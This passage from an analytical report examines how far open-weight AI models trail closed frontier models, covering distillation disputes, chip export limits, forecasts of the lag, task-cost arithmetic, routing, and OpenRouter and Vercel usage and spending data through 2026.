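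Smaller students also lose more of their teacher's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distillation is oversold. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that uses distillation. In Beren's view, a teacher model's outputs mainly give the student a starting point, and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts at tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 to reason without any distilled examples, though less efficiently. Chinese firms could also pay experts in China to write worked solutions, as American firms do, but distillation is cheaper. Lambert credits distillation with a large part of the catch-up but expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning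 grows. Beren gives good reasons to think followers could manage without distillation, but does not estimate how much time they would lose.

#### The accusations against Chinese developers

American laboratories accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission and on a very large scale. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from an American policy group, collects Anthropic's counts of exchanges with its Claude models:

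| Developer | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | at least 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | at least 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | at least 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | at least 150,000 |

Anthropic's February and June disclosures describe about 49,000 fraudulent accounts in total. SCSP explains that some users reach American models through "transfer stations", relay services that hide a request's origin, although using one does not prove that a customer is distilling.

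The figure for Moonshot AI rose in September, when Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to the company, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. OpenAI also accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation that month, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. They wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way, and added that American firms also help supply the training data.

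These accusers are not neutral. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for the narrowing gap while urging tighter export controls. The House committees received classified briefings, but they also consulted the American developers. SCSP warns that Anthropic's counts are allegations that nobody has independently verified. The Chinese companies have said little in reply. Moonshot AI did not immediately respond to questions about distillation in November. *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese trade-press essay in TMTPost, notes that the accused firms have not publicly confirmed all the details of Anthropic's account.

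#### How many months it saves

Even a precise count of exchanges would not be enough to tell how many months distillation saves. SCSP concedes that Chinese developers have made engineering gains of their own, and that benchmark data cannot separate these from gains due to distillation. scaling01 also accepts that distillation helps but considers the size of its effect unknown.

By the lag formula, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a twofold compute saving from distillation is worth roughly four months and a threefold saving roughly six. A developer that lost access to its teacher model would lose that much time only if it didn't replace distillation with anything else. Beren's alternatives would recover some of the time, so these figures are closer to an upper limit for savings of this size.

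### What could widen the gap

Safeguards against distillation may already be slowing open-weight developers. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were partly responsible. Similar safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly slowed Moonshot AI too and led it to distill from Google's and Meta's models instead. These accounts come from anonymous sources, but if they are right, distillation had been saving both companies at least some time. They also suggest that safeguards at two American firms will have a limited effect while other strong models remain easier to copy.

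Chip limits may do more damage. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot AI trains its models on computing power rented abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until around mid-2027. The company is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, but *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) cites a person familiar with its operations who said that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

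If Moonshot AI released models once a year, and they were still as far behind the frontier at release as they are now, its average lag would grow by three months and its lag just before each release would grow by six. Other developers could release models in between, including American ones that the rule doesn't affect, but Amazon's Ergo was already about six months behind when it came out.

Rising training costs could make it harder for any developer to keep up with the frontier, wherever it is based. Matsuoka projects that a frontier training run will cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, depending on the price of memory chips. If a developer's budget doesn't keep pace, its effective compute would grow more slowly than the leader's, and its lag would lengthen each year.

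Closed developers can also use their best models to help build the next ones. This is called recursive self-improvement when each generation speeds up work on the next. These developers can run more copies than their rivals and start before the public has access. According to TMTPost, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and judged that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research was probably the main cause. If followers had stayed at the old pace, their lag would have grown by nearly six months in a year. The measurements for 2026 show no consistent widening of that size, which suggests that the followers sped up too.

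Open-weight developers also have AI tools for research. scaling01 found Kimi K3 level with Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient low-level code for AI chips, which makes experiments cheaper to run. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, an interview by Lambert (2026), Denain, of Epoch AI, saw no strong evidence in what OpenAI and Anthropic had published by September that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. The most striking sign was that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the firm's coding agent, was doubling every month, though that might partly reflect researchers switching from ChatGPT.

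The gap would widen immediately if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing weights, even if their models kept improving. In April, Epoch AI saw Alibaba leaning towards closed releases, while Baidu had moved towards open ones after DeepSeek published R1. Closed developers can also withhold models, which prevents followers from training on those models' outputs.

### Forecasts of the lag

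In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors because of export controls, chip technology that is still maturing, and the crackdown on distillation. A widening gap is plausible because each of these would reduce the followers' effective compute relative to the leaders'. A nine-month gap would be within the range since 2023, during which Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months.

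Forecasters had suggested similar lags before the new chip rule. In February, Lambert thought open models would most likely stay six to nine months behind. scaling01's July projections imply that Moonshot AI will match Claude Mythos Preview after a lag of 8.6 months and Z.ai after 8.8. Those projections assumed that past rates of progress would continue, which is less likely if Moonshot AI's release cycle doubles in length. Epoch AI thought the gap between Chinese and American models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but was less sure about the longer run, when China may produce enough advanced chips of its own.

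All these forecasts assume that the leaders keep advancing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap would change if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, based on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. Chinese developers would keep advancing and narrow the gap if the home-grown part is large, but would slow down too if they depend mostly on American models.

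## Why a weaker model can be enough for most tasks

A lag of a few months matters to a customer only if the customer has tasks that the best closed model can do and the best open-weight model can't. In a simplified picture, each task has a difficulty and each AI model has a capability on the same scale, and a model can do every task below its capability and none above it. If the best open-weight model is at 142 and the best closed model is at 150, either can do a task at 130, so the customer can choose on price. Only the closed model can do a task at 145, and a task at 160 has to go to a person.

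The closed model's advantage in ability then consists entirely of the tasks between the two capabilities. If F(x) is the share of all tasks with a difficulty below x, C is the closed model's capability and g is the score gap, then

share only the closed model can do = F(C) − F(C − g)

### A fixed list of tasks

Suppose the list of tasks never changes and their difficulties follow a bell curve, with an invented average of 150 and an invented standard deviation of 10. The gap in the table is 8 points, which is the average Epoch AI found for early 2026 and about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

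| Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed model can do | Open-weight model can do | Only the closed model can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 132 | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| 150 | 142 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 160 | 152 | 84% | 58% | 26% |
| 170 | 162 | 98% | 88% | 9% |
| 180 | 172 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 1% |

As both models improve, the share of tasks that only the closed model can do rises to a peak of about 31%, when the average task's difficulty falls between the two models' abilities, and then shrinks towards zero. People who expect open-weight models to take over are usually describing the lower half of this table. They may be right about a given kind of work, but they need to show that models can already do most of it.

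Open-weight models have clearly caught up on some tasks, such as the grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) finds that both open and closed models had effectively solved the test within 16 months of GPT-3.5's score in December 2022. By late 2024, a DeepSeek model matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96%. Since then, users who need only grade-school arithmetic have had no reason to pay for a frontier model.

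The decline in the exclusive share also depends on the gap staying fixed in points. If faster progress at the frontier widened the gap to 16 points, a closed model at 170 would have an exclusive share of 32% instead of 9%.

### Tasks that better models create

The list of tasks may change, because people find new uses for models as they improve. If the average difficulty in the example rose by 10 points each time the models improved by 10 points, the exclusive share would stay at 29%. It could even rise if most new tasks were just within the newest model's abilities, which is plausible when people design products around what that model can barely do.

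The two sides of the market debate differ mainly on whether corporate work is a fixed list of tasks. Supporters of open weights assume that it consists of coding, summarising, data extraction and customer service, most of which, as Axios put it, does not require the smartest model. Supporters of closed models think the list can grow. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), addressed to finance chiefs, argues that greater efficiency makes existing tasks cheaper while greater capability "makes entirely new kinds of work possible."

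The history of AI models so far fits the second assumption better. In Interconnects, Lambert describes attention moving from chat, maths and simple code just after ChatGPT's launch to complex coding and agent tasks by early 2026, with closed developers spending enormous sums to master whichever tasks are current. Cloutier and colleagues see the same cycle in benchmarks, which people replace once the best models master them.

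The October 2026 change to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows how much the choice of tests can affect the measured gap between open-weight and closed models. On the old version, GLM-5.3 scored 60, against 63 for Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*). On the new version, which has two new tests and three upgraded ones, GLM-5.3 scores only 32 (Artificial Analysis), against 57 for the closed model GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*). The gap grew from 3 points to 25, although GLM-5.3 had not changed. Harder tasks are only part of the reason, because GPT-6 Astra is also newer than Opus 5, and most of the new index uses private questions, on which open-weight models tend to do worse.

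None of this shows how much of customers' work is new and hard. Benchmark writers choose tasks that separate the best models from the rest, so benchmarks can get harder as models improve even if most office work does not. The new work might also be a small share of tasks but a large share of their total value.

### What a failure costs

The threshold model treats ability as all or nothing. In practice a model succeeds at a given kind of task with some probability, and the buyer has to weigh a higher price against fewer failures. Take these invented figures: an open-weight model costs $0.20 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while a closed model costs $2.00 and succeeds 95% of the time. If each failure costs the buyer L dollars, the expected cost per task is

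open-weight model: 0.20 + 0.20 × L

closed model: 2.00 + 0.05 × L

The two are equal when L, the cost of a failure, is $12. This break-even point is the difference in price ($1.80) divided by the difference in success rate (0.15). Twelve dollars is 24 minutes of work for someone paid $30 an hour. Fixing a wrong tag on a support ticket costs less than that, while a wrong clause in a signed contract costs far more. Two companies facing the same prices can therefore be right to choose different models.

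The break-even point is sensitive to the closed model's price. If the model cost $0.50 instead of $2.00, it would be worth buying whenever a failure cost more than $2.

OpenAI recommends a related measure, the cost per successful task. This is the total spent on the work, including staff time, review and retries, divided by the number of results that were good enough. With the invented figures and no staff time, a success costs 25 cents on the open-weight model and $2.11 on the closed one. But if reviewing each attempt takes $9.40 of staff time, a success costs $12 on either. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells the more expensive models, but the arithmetic is sound wherever people have to check the output.

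The weaker model does much better when software can check its output. For example, a program can run a set of tests on new code and run the model again if they fail. With one retry, the open-weight model in the example would succeed 96% of the time at an average cost of 24 cents, which is both more reliable and cheaper than the closed model. This holds only if its failures are random. If a task is beyond its capability, the second attempt will fail too.

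### Long tasks

Hardly any customer would notice the difference between a model that is 99% reliable on a single step and one that is 97% reliable, but the difference becomes large over many steps. If every step has to go right, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 50-step task would therefore succeed about 60% of the time with the first model and about 22% of the time with the second.

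By the same calculation, the more reliable model can take 68 steps before it is more likely than not to have failed, while the other can take 22, about a third as many.

This may be why open-weight models look so much weaker on Amazon's very long software tasks. If each task had 50 equally hard steps, Ergo's 20.5% and Claude Fable 5.2's 72.6% would correspond to 96.9% and 99.4% reliability per step. Kimchi's *GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 on one leaderboard* (2026), a vendor blog post, similarly reported that as of August 2026 open-weight models were within one to three points of the frontier on individual coding benchmarks, at a sixth to a thirtieth of the cost, but that frontier models kept their lead on long agent tasks. GLM-5.2 won on that leaderboard by about 10 Elo points, which corresponds to being preferred in 51% of direct comparisons.

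The formula counts any mistake as failing the whole task, which makes long tasks look worse for weak models than they need to be. Suppose software checks the work after every ten steps and lets the model redo a failed block once. The 97% model would then finish the 50 steps about 70% of the time, and the 99% model about 96% of the time. The stronger model is still more reliable, but by much less. Companies can make a weaker model adequate by dividing up the work, provided they can tell whether each part is right.

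Coding is the most valuable work for which there is much evidence, and it includes both short and long tasks. Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, say nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. But they judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. A few months earlier, SemiAnalysis reported that its own staff had been using Claude Opus daily for coding and were starting to use GPT-5.5 as well. That report doesn't contradict the later judgement, because it describes habits that predate Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The buyer's sum also predicts such habits at a firm whose analysts' time is expensive.

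### Routing

A company can use different models for different tasks. Routing software sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. The software can estimate a request's difficulty and choose a model in advance, or it can try a cheap model first, check the answer, and pass failures on to a stronger one.

The savings can be large. Take 100 tasks at the invented prices above, and assume that the closed model can do everything the open-weight one can:

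| Method | Cost | Tasks done |
|---|---|---|
| Send everything to the closed model | $200 | 95 |
| Try the open-weight model first and pass on its 20 failures | $60 | 95 |
| Predict perfectly which model each task needs | $46 | 95 |

Trying the open-weight model first saves $1.40 per task, so it is worthwhile only if the extra checking costs less than that. Predicting which model a task needs avoids the check but risks misjudging the task. Each hard task mistakenly sent to the open-weight model saves $1.80 but fails. With perfect prediction, the closed model would handle 15% of the tasks and account for 65% of the spending, so good routing would not necessarily ruin the firms that sell frontier models.

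Routing can also use only closed models. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, released in October 2026, divides coding work between closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Artificial Analysis, it scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding index at half the cost per task. So a router creates demand for cheap, adequate models, but the firms that sell the expensive models can meet that demand themselves.

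### Which models give the most for the money

The price-performance frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both price and capability. A customer who cared only about price and capability would always choose from this set. Checking which of its models are open-weight therefore directly tests whether the cheapest adequate model is usually open-weight.

In late 2025, a weaker model was often enough. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined archived prices with records of how many tokens each model used on a test to calculate the cost of the whole test, rather than the price per token. In November 2025, open-weight models made the fewest errors for a given cost across most of the low and middle cost range on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The models with the fewest errors overall were mostly closed. These results are about answering questions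 and provide little evidence about agent work, because the data included hardly any open-weight models on the software test.

Gundlach and colleagues also found support for both sides of the argument about fixed and growing lists. The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, so tasks quickly became cheap once a model could do them. But the cost of running the best model at the time rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

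Artificial Analysis reported in *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026) that nine of the 13 models on its frontier were open-weight. The three leading ones scored three to eight points below the top closed models, at between a sixth and a half of the price. They were much further behind on the hardest tests, scoring 4% to 12% on research-level physics problems, against 27% for GPT-5.5.

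#### Nearly as good as an inadequate model

A model can be on the price-performance frontier and still not be good enough for a task such as choosing cancer treatment. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 treatment decisions, 1,586 from American clinical guidelines and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. Three models were on the frontier: the open-weight GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, and the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet got 37.2% of the guideline questions right and GLM-5.1 got 32.5%. The run cost $20.68 on Sonnet and $3.73 on GLM-5.1. GPT-5.5 cost $38.60, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from GLM-5.1's.

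Sonnet is the better buy for questions about cancer treatment, even though GLM-5.1 achieves most of Sonnet's score for less than a fifth of the price. Sonnet costs $17 more, which is less than a cent per question, and leads by 4.7 points on the guideline questions. That lead justifies the higher price if a wrong answer costs more than about 18 cents, and a wrong answer about cancer treatment costs far more. When both models are very cheap compared with the work, the ratio of their prices is almost no help in choosing between them.

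The kind of error also matters, because a single success rate does not distinguish between errors with very different consequences. GPT-5.5 recommended action too early on about 21% of the guideline questions, while seven of the models, including all five that the comparison classed as open-weight, did so on only 4% to 8%. On the colorectal cases, GLM-5.1 matched the treating doctors' choice 33.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% for Sonnet. The closed models were therefore not better in every respect.

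Open-weight models did worst on two kinds of question that required choosing the right guideline pathway before reasoning within it. They scored between 0% and 10% on these, while GPT-5.5 scored 14% and 19%. For 42% of the decisions, no model gave the correct answer. GLM-5.1 was nearly as good as the best model at this work, but neither was good enough to rely on.

#### The shift of autumn 2026

By October 2026, closed models were the most capable choice at most prices, according to Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026). Village sells a data product that customers can use inside Claude and ChatGPT, and the study also advertises that product, but its method is public. Village estimates each model's capability from published benchmark results and its cost per task from what evaluators paid. It then sets 201 budgets, from 1% of the cost of GPT-5 at high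 effort to three times that cost, and finds the most capable model available within each. That model was open-weight for 3% of the budgets on 31 October, down from 41% at the end of June.

The method exaggerates the change in two ways. It assigns each budget entirely to the best model, so an open-weight model that is slightly weaker than a closed one at the same price is not counted. The decline was smaller by number of models, with open-weight models making up 8 of the 19 on Village's frontier in June and 5 of 21 in October. It also spaces the budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale, regardless of how much customers spend at each level, so the range from 1% to 2% of GPT-5's cost counts as much as the range from 100% to 200%. Extending the budgets to run from 0.3% of GPT-5's cost to ten times its cost raises the October figure from 3% to 16%, because tiny open-weight models win at the lowest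 budgets.

The share has swung widely before. It was 52% at the end of September 2025, 30% in December, 26% in March 2026, 41% in June and 20% in September. Village attributes the peaks to single releases, usually from DeepSeek, and finds that closed developers took back about half the gain or more by the next quarter. The October figure was the lowest it had measured, but it is a snapshot from a month before Amazon published Ergo.

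Results from Artificial Analysis show the same contest through the summer and autumn. In July, GPT-5.6 Luna, Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5 cost 21 to 31 cents per task, below the 32 cents GLM-5.2 had cost a week earlier. At the end of the month, DeepSeek released an update to V4 Flash that scored 50 at about 3 cents per task and was alone at the cheap end of the chart Willison reproduced in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. In September, Artificial Analysis found that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 for 55 cents, while GLM-5.3 scored 60 for 68 cents. These results support the direction of Village's finding but can't confirm the 3% because none of them measures a share of budgets.

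Village credits most of the autumn shift to two cheap OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). A job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 costs 20 cents on Luna, compared with 27 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash off-peak. Village suggests that closed developers can charge so little because they distill their own best models, release whole families at once, and serve enough customers to spread their costs. Distillation helps the leader here because a closed developer can train a small model on its flagship's outputs within weeks, while its rivals have to start from weaker models or break the developer's terms of use.

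The weaker model that is enough for a customer may therefore be a closed one. The second premise of the market claim is that open-weight models are the cheapest adequate choice. This was true over much of the price range in June 2026 but over little of it in October.

However, price lists don't show every advantage of open weights. Village used the prices of hosted services, and a company that keeps its own hardware busy may pay less. Prices also differ for cached input. An agent rereads the same instructions and files at every step, and developers charge less for this repeated text. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Sol和Luna，API价格降至低价区间挑战DeepSeek* (2026) puts DeepSeek's off-peak price for cached input at 0.02 yuan per million tokens, while OpenAI's 90% discount brings Luna's to about 0.07 yuan. If 95% of an agent's input is cached, reading a million tokens costs about 0.07 yuan on V4.1 Flash and 0.10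 on Luna, so the open-weight model's input is cheaper in this case. Huxiu also rates V4.1 Flash clearly more capable than Luna.

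## What usage data show: tokens, spending and customers

The best public evidence of which models customers choose comes from routing services, or gateways. A developer connects a program to a gateway once and can then send requests to models from dozens of companies. The gateway records the tokens used and the money spent. Two gateways, OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway, publish detailed figures. On both, open-weight models went from a minority of tokens to a large majority during 2026, but closed models continued to account for most of the spending.

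### Tokens

The 2025 *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, put the open-weight share at about 30%. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* covers the following year, with 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests. The open-weight share was 31% in the week of 1 December 2025, 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later.

Closed models lost share on OpenRouter even though their use grew fast. The service handled 5.4 trillion tokens in that first week and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Closed-model use therefore rose fifteenfold, from about 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion, while open-weight use rose more than a hundredfold, from 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion.

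Most of the open-weight tokens went to Chinese models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers are Chinese. Those seven had 83% of open-weight tokens over the year and 87% in the last eight weeks. At that rate, they handled about two-thirds of all tokens on OpenRouter in late November. OpenRouter has customers in many countries, so these figures don't measure the share of tokens that American companies send to Chinese models.

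The totals also depend heavily on a few models. *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of open-weight tokens fell to 17% in March and reached 65% in November, after it released a series of cheap Flash models. Meta's Llama models once had a third of open-weight tokens and now have less than 0.1%. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show that an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, 28% less than a week earlier. That implies about 108 trillion in the earlier week, roughly two-fifths of all tokens on the platform. Tencent's Hy4 flash lost 65% of its tokens in the same week, so a model's share on a single date is not very informative.

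Vercel, which hosts web applications, draws its figures from a different group of customers. Its gateway serves mostly finished products, and its first index used data from more than 200,000 teams. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) put open-weight models' share of tokens at 11% in April and 29% in June. The share was 36% in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026) and 56% in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026). Heise online (2026) reported that it had passed 70% by mid-October.

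At least through July, Vercel calculated these shares conservatively, counting only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai and leaving out other open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Kitson gives the April share as 13%, so Vercel has apparently revised its earlier figures, but the two-point difference is too small to explain a rise of more than forty points.

### Spending

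In June, open-weight models accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens and just under 4% of spending. The ratio of spending share to token share was about 0.14 for open-weight models (4 divided by 29) and 1.35 for closed ones (96 divided by 71), so an average open-weight token cost about a tenth as much as an average closed one.

If t is the open-weight share of tokens and r is the average open-weight price divided by the average closed price, then

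open-weight share of spending = rt / (rt + 1 − t)

If r is 0.1, a token share of 56% should give about 11% of spending. Kitson's figure for August was higher, at 14%, because open-weight tokens had become more expensive relative to closed ones.

| Gateway and period in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Implied price ratio (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June | 29% | just under 4% | 0.10 |
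| Vercel, July | 36% | 8.6% | 0.17 |
| Vercel, August | 56% | 14% | 0.13 |
| OpenRouter, late November | 78% | just over 25% | about 0.10 |

If open-weight models cost a tenth as much per token as closed models, they would need 91% of tokens to reach half of spending. Their 70% share of tokens on Vercel in October would make up about 23% of spending at the August price ratio.

*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) notes that Vercel's spending figures are estimates. Many teams bring their own accounts with model developers, so Vercel values every request at the published list price. If large customers negotiate discounts on closed models, closed models' true share of spending is lower than estimated.

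The price ratio rose in July because customers adopted more expensive open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 brought in more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and Vercel credits the two developers with more than 90% of the growth in open-weight spending share. By then DeepSeek had a quarter of all tokens on the gateway, up from less than 1% in April, but its share of spending had barely changed. Most of its gain in token share came from Google, whose share fell from nearly 40% to 11% over the same months. Much of the early open-weight growth therefore came at the cheap end of the market, where a closed developer had little revenue to lose.

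Spending on closed models through the gateway also kept rising. Total spending grew by 37% in July and closed models' share of it fell from about 96% to 91.4%, so spending on closed models grew by about 30%. Anthropic alone received 65% of the spending with 30% of the tokens, and it still received 64% of the spending in August.

Token share and spending share also differ among OpenAI's own models. In the first half of September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol made up 27% of OpenAI's tokens on Vercel's gateway but 71% of the spending on its models, Kitson reports. Part of the gap between token share and spending share therefore comes from price differences between models, and it would remain if every model were closed.

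#### Where the money has moved

Developers of closed models have the most to lose in coding. In October and November, the updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for 33% of the tokens OpenRouter customers used for coding, according to Zhang. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 3.5% of the tokens but 27% of the spending. Customers paid an average of about 59 cents per million tokens for Opus and 2 cents for the DeepSeek model. If those averages also hold for coding, the DeepSeek model accounted for about 9% of the spending.

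Yet Anthropic's share of what OpenRouter's customers spent on programming fell from 76% in January to 39% in November, while the combined share of Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek rose to 34%, from 4% a year earlier. This is the best evidence against the view that customers will always pay for a frontier model when the work is valuable. But it comes from one gateway, and on Vercel's gateway Anthropic still received more than 80% of coding-agent spending in July. Kimi K3 was only two weeks old then, so some of the difference may be because the OpenRouter figure is more recent. OpenRouter's customers may also be quicker to try alternatives.

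The developer of an open-weight model does not receive all the money spent on it, because other companies can also host the model and charge for its use. Zhang counts 50 hosting providers selling access to the updated V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, at effective prices from 0.64 to 10.7 cents per million tokens.

### Why tokens are a poor measure of tasks

Most tokens on OpenRouter now come from agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a job. OpenRouter identifies customers' programs by their keys and classifies each key using seven signals, including how often the program uses tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. Keys classified as agents accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. The classification is based on the program's behaviour, so a person may still be closely watching some of these agents.

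Agents reread earlier material at every step, so their average request in October had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the average human request. Zhang reports that by November, agents read 94 tokens for every one they wrote, and 91% of what they read came from a cache. About 90% of the tokens agents used were therefore text the service had already processed. A model's high token share may mainly reflect this rereading.

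Agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November but only 21% of requests, so the open-weight share of requests could be very different from the 78% open-weight share of tokens. If all requests from agents are of similar length, the open-weight share of requests could be anywhere from about 21%, if agents sent all the open-weight tokens, to about 94%, if agents sent all the closed tokens. Counting requests doesn't give the number of tasks either, because an agent's conversation lasted 112 turns on average and a person's lasted six.

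Token counts also include free use, which is weak evidence of what people would pay for. In early December, customers sent 4.56 trillion tokens a week to a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, enough to rank it ninth on OpenRouter's list.

### Customers outside the gateways

People who choose a gateway are unusually ready to switch models, because gateways are designed to make switching easy. Vercel describes switching on its gateway as a one-line code change. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. A bank that has spent a year getting its legal department to approve one supplier would behave differently, and would probably not appear in these data.

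Even these customers do not all move towards cheaper models. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, a quarter cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter increased it by at least 20%. Cost per token tended to fall for teams that had been paying a lot and rise for those that had been paying little.

The gateways are also small beside closed developers' direct sales. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of 14 cents per million paid tokens in late November. Even if they had paid that rate for all 250 trillion tokens in a week, they would have spent $35 million, or about $1.8 billion a year. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, over 35 times as much. Every open-weight model on OpenRouter could therefore double its income without much changing how spending is divided across the whole market.

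Company card and invoice data cover some buyers that gateways miss. Ramp, which handles spending for American businesses, publishes an index of its customers' AI payments. Fortune (2026) reported in August that 6.1% of businesses that paid for AI in July paid a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, though Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

Such payments are an imperfect way to count open-weight customers. The count leaves out companies that run downloaded weights on their own hardware, and probably those that use Amazon's Bedrock, because a Bedrock payment looks like any other cloud bill. The count may also include companies that pay one of these platforms but use it mostly for closed models.

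Ramp's data show the same turn towards cheaper models as the gateways do. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, 41% less than in March. Frontier models' share of usage had dropped from about 53% in early August to 45%, though much of the other 55% may have gone to cheaper closed models rather than open-weight ones. Ramp also found that the top 1% of spenders, who bring in about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. With revenue this concentrated, a few hundred large buyers could change the spending shares more than thousands of small ones.

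Only one figure, from Vercel, counts customers and includes every open-weight model regardless of who hosts it. In June, roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in a live product. Open-weight models had 29% of the tokens that month, so a fairly small group of heavy users must have produced most of that volume.

### The missing demand of 2025

Until 2026, economists had the opposite puzzle of why so few customers used open-weight models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combined OpenRouter's usage and price data with model scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena. Closed models had 80% of tokens on average and over 95% of revenue. They cost about six times as much as open-weight models but scored only about 10% higher. Open-weight models usually caught up with a given closed model within three to six months.

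Many customers paid more for a closed model than they would have for an open-weight model with a higher benchmark score. Nagle and Yue call such closed models "dominated." They simulated switching everyone using a dominated model to a better and cheaper open-weight one, and average prices fell by over 70%. On OpenRouter, the switch would have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of the money spent through the platform, depending on how they matched the models.

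To estimate savings across the whole market, they applied these percentages to three estimates of its size, ranging from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion. The resulting savings range from $20.1 billion, about 57% of the smallest market estimate, to $48.3 billion, 80% of the largest. Their preferred estimate is $24.8 billion, about 70% of the smallest. They assumed throughout that customers elsewhere resemble OpenRouter's, which made up just under 1% of the market.

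Nagle and Yue suggest that customers stayed with closed models because of switching costs, trust in known brands, lack of information or reluctance to use foreign models. They cannot tell these causes apart with their data. They acknowledge that they observe only prices and scores, and that customers may care about many other things.

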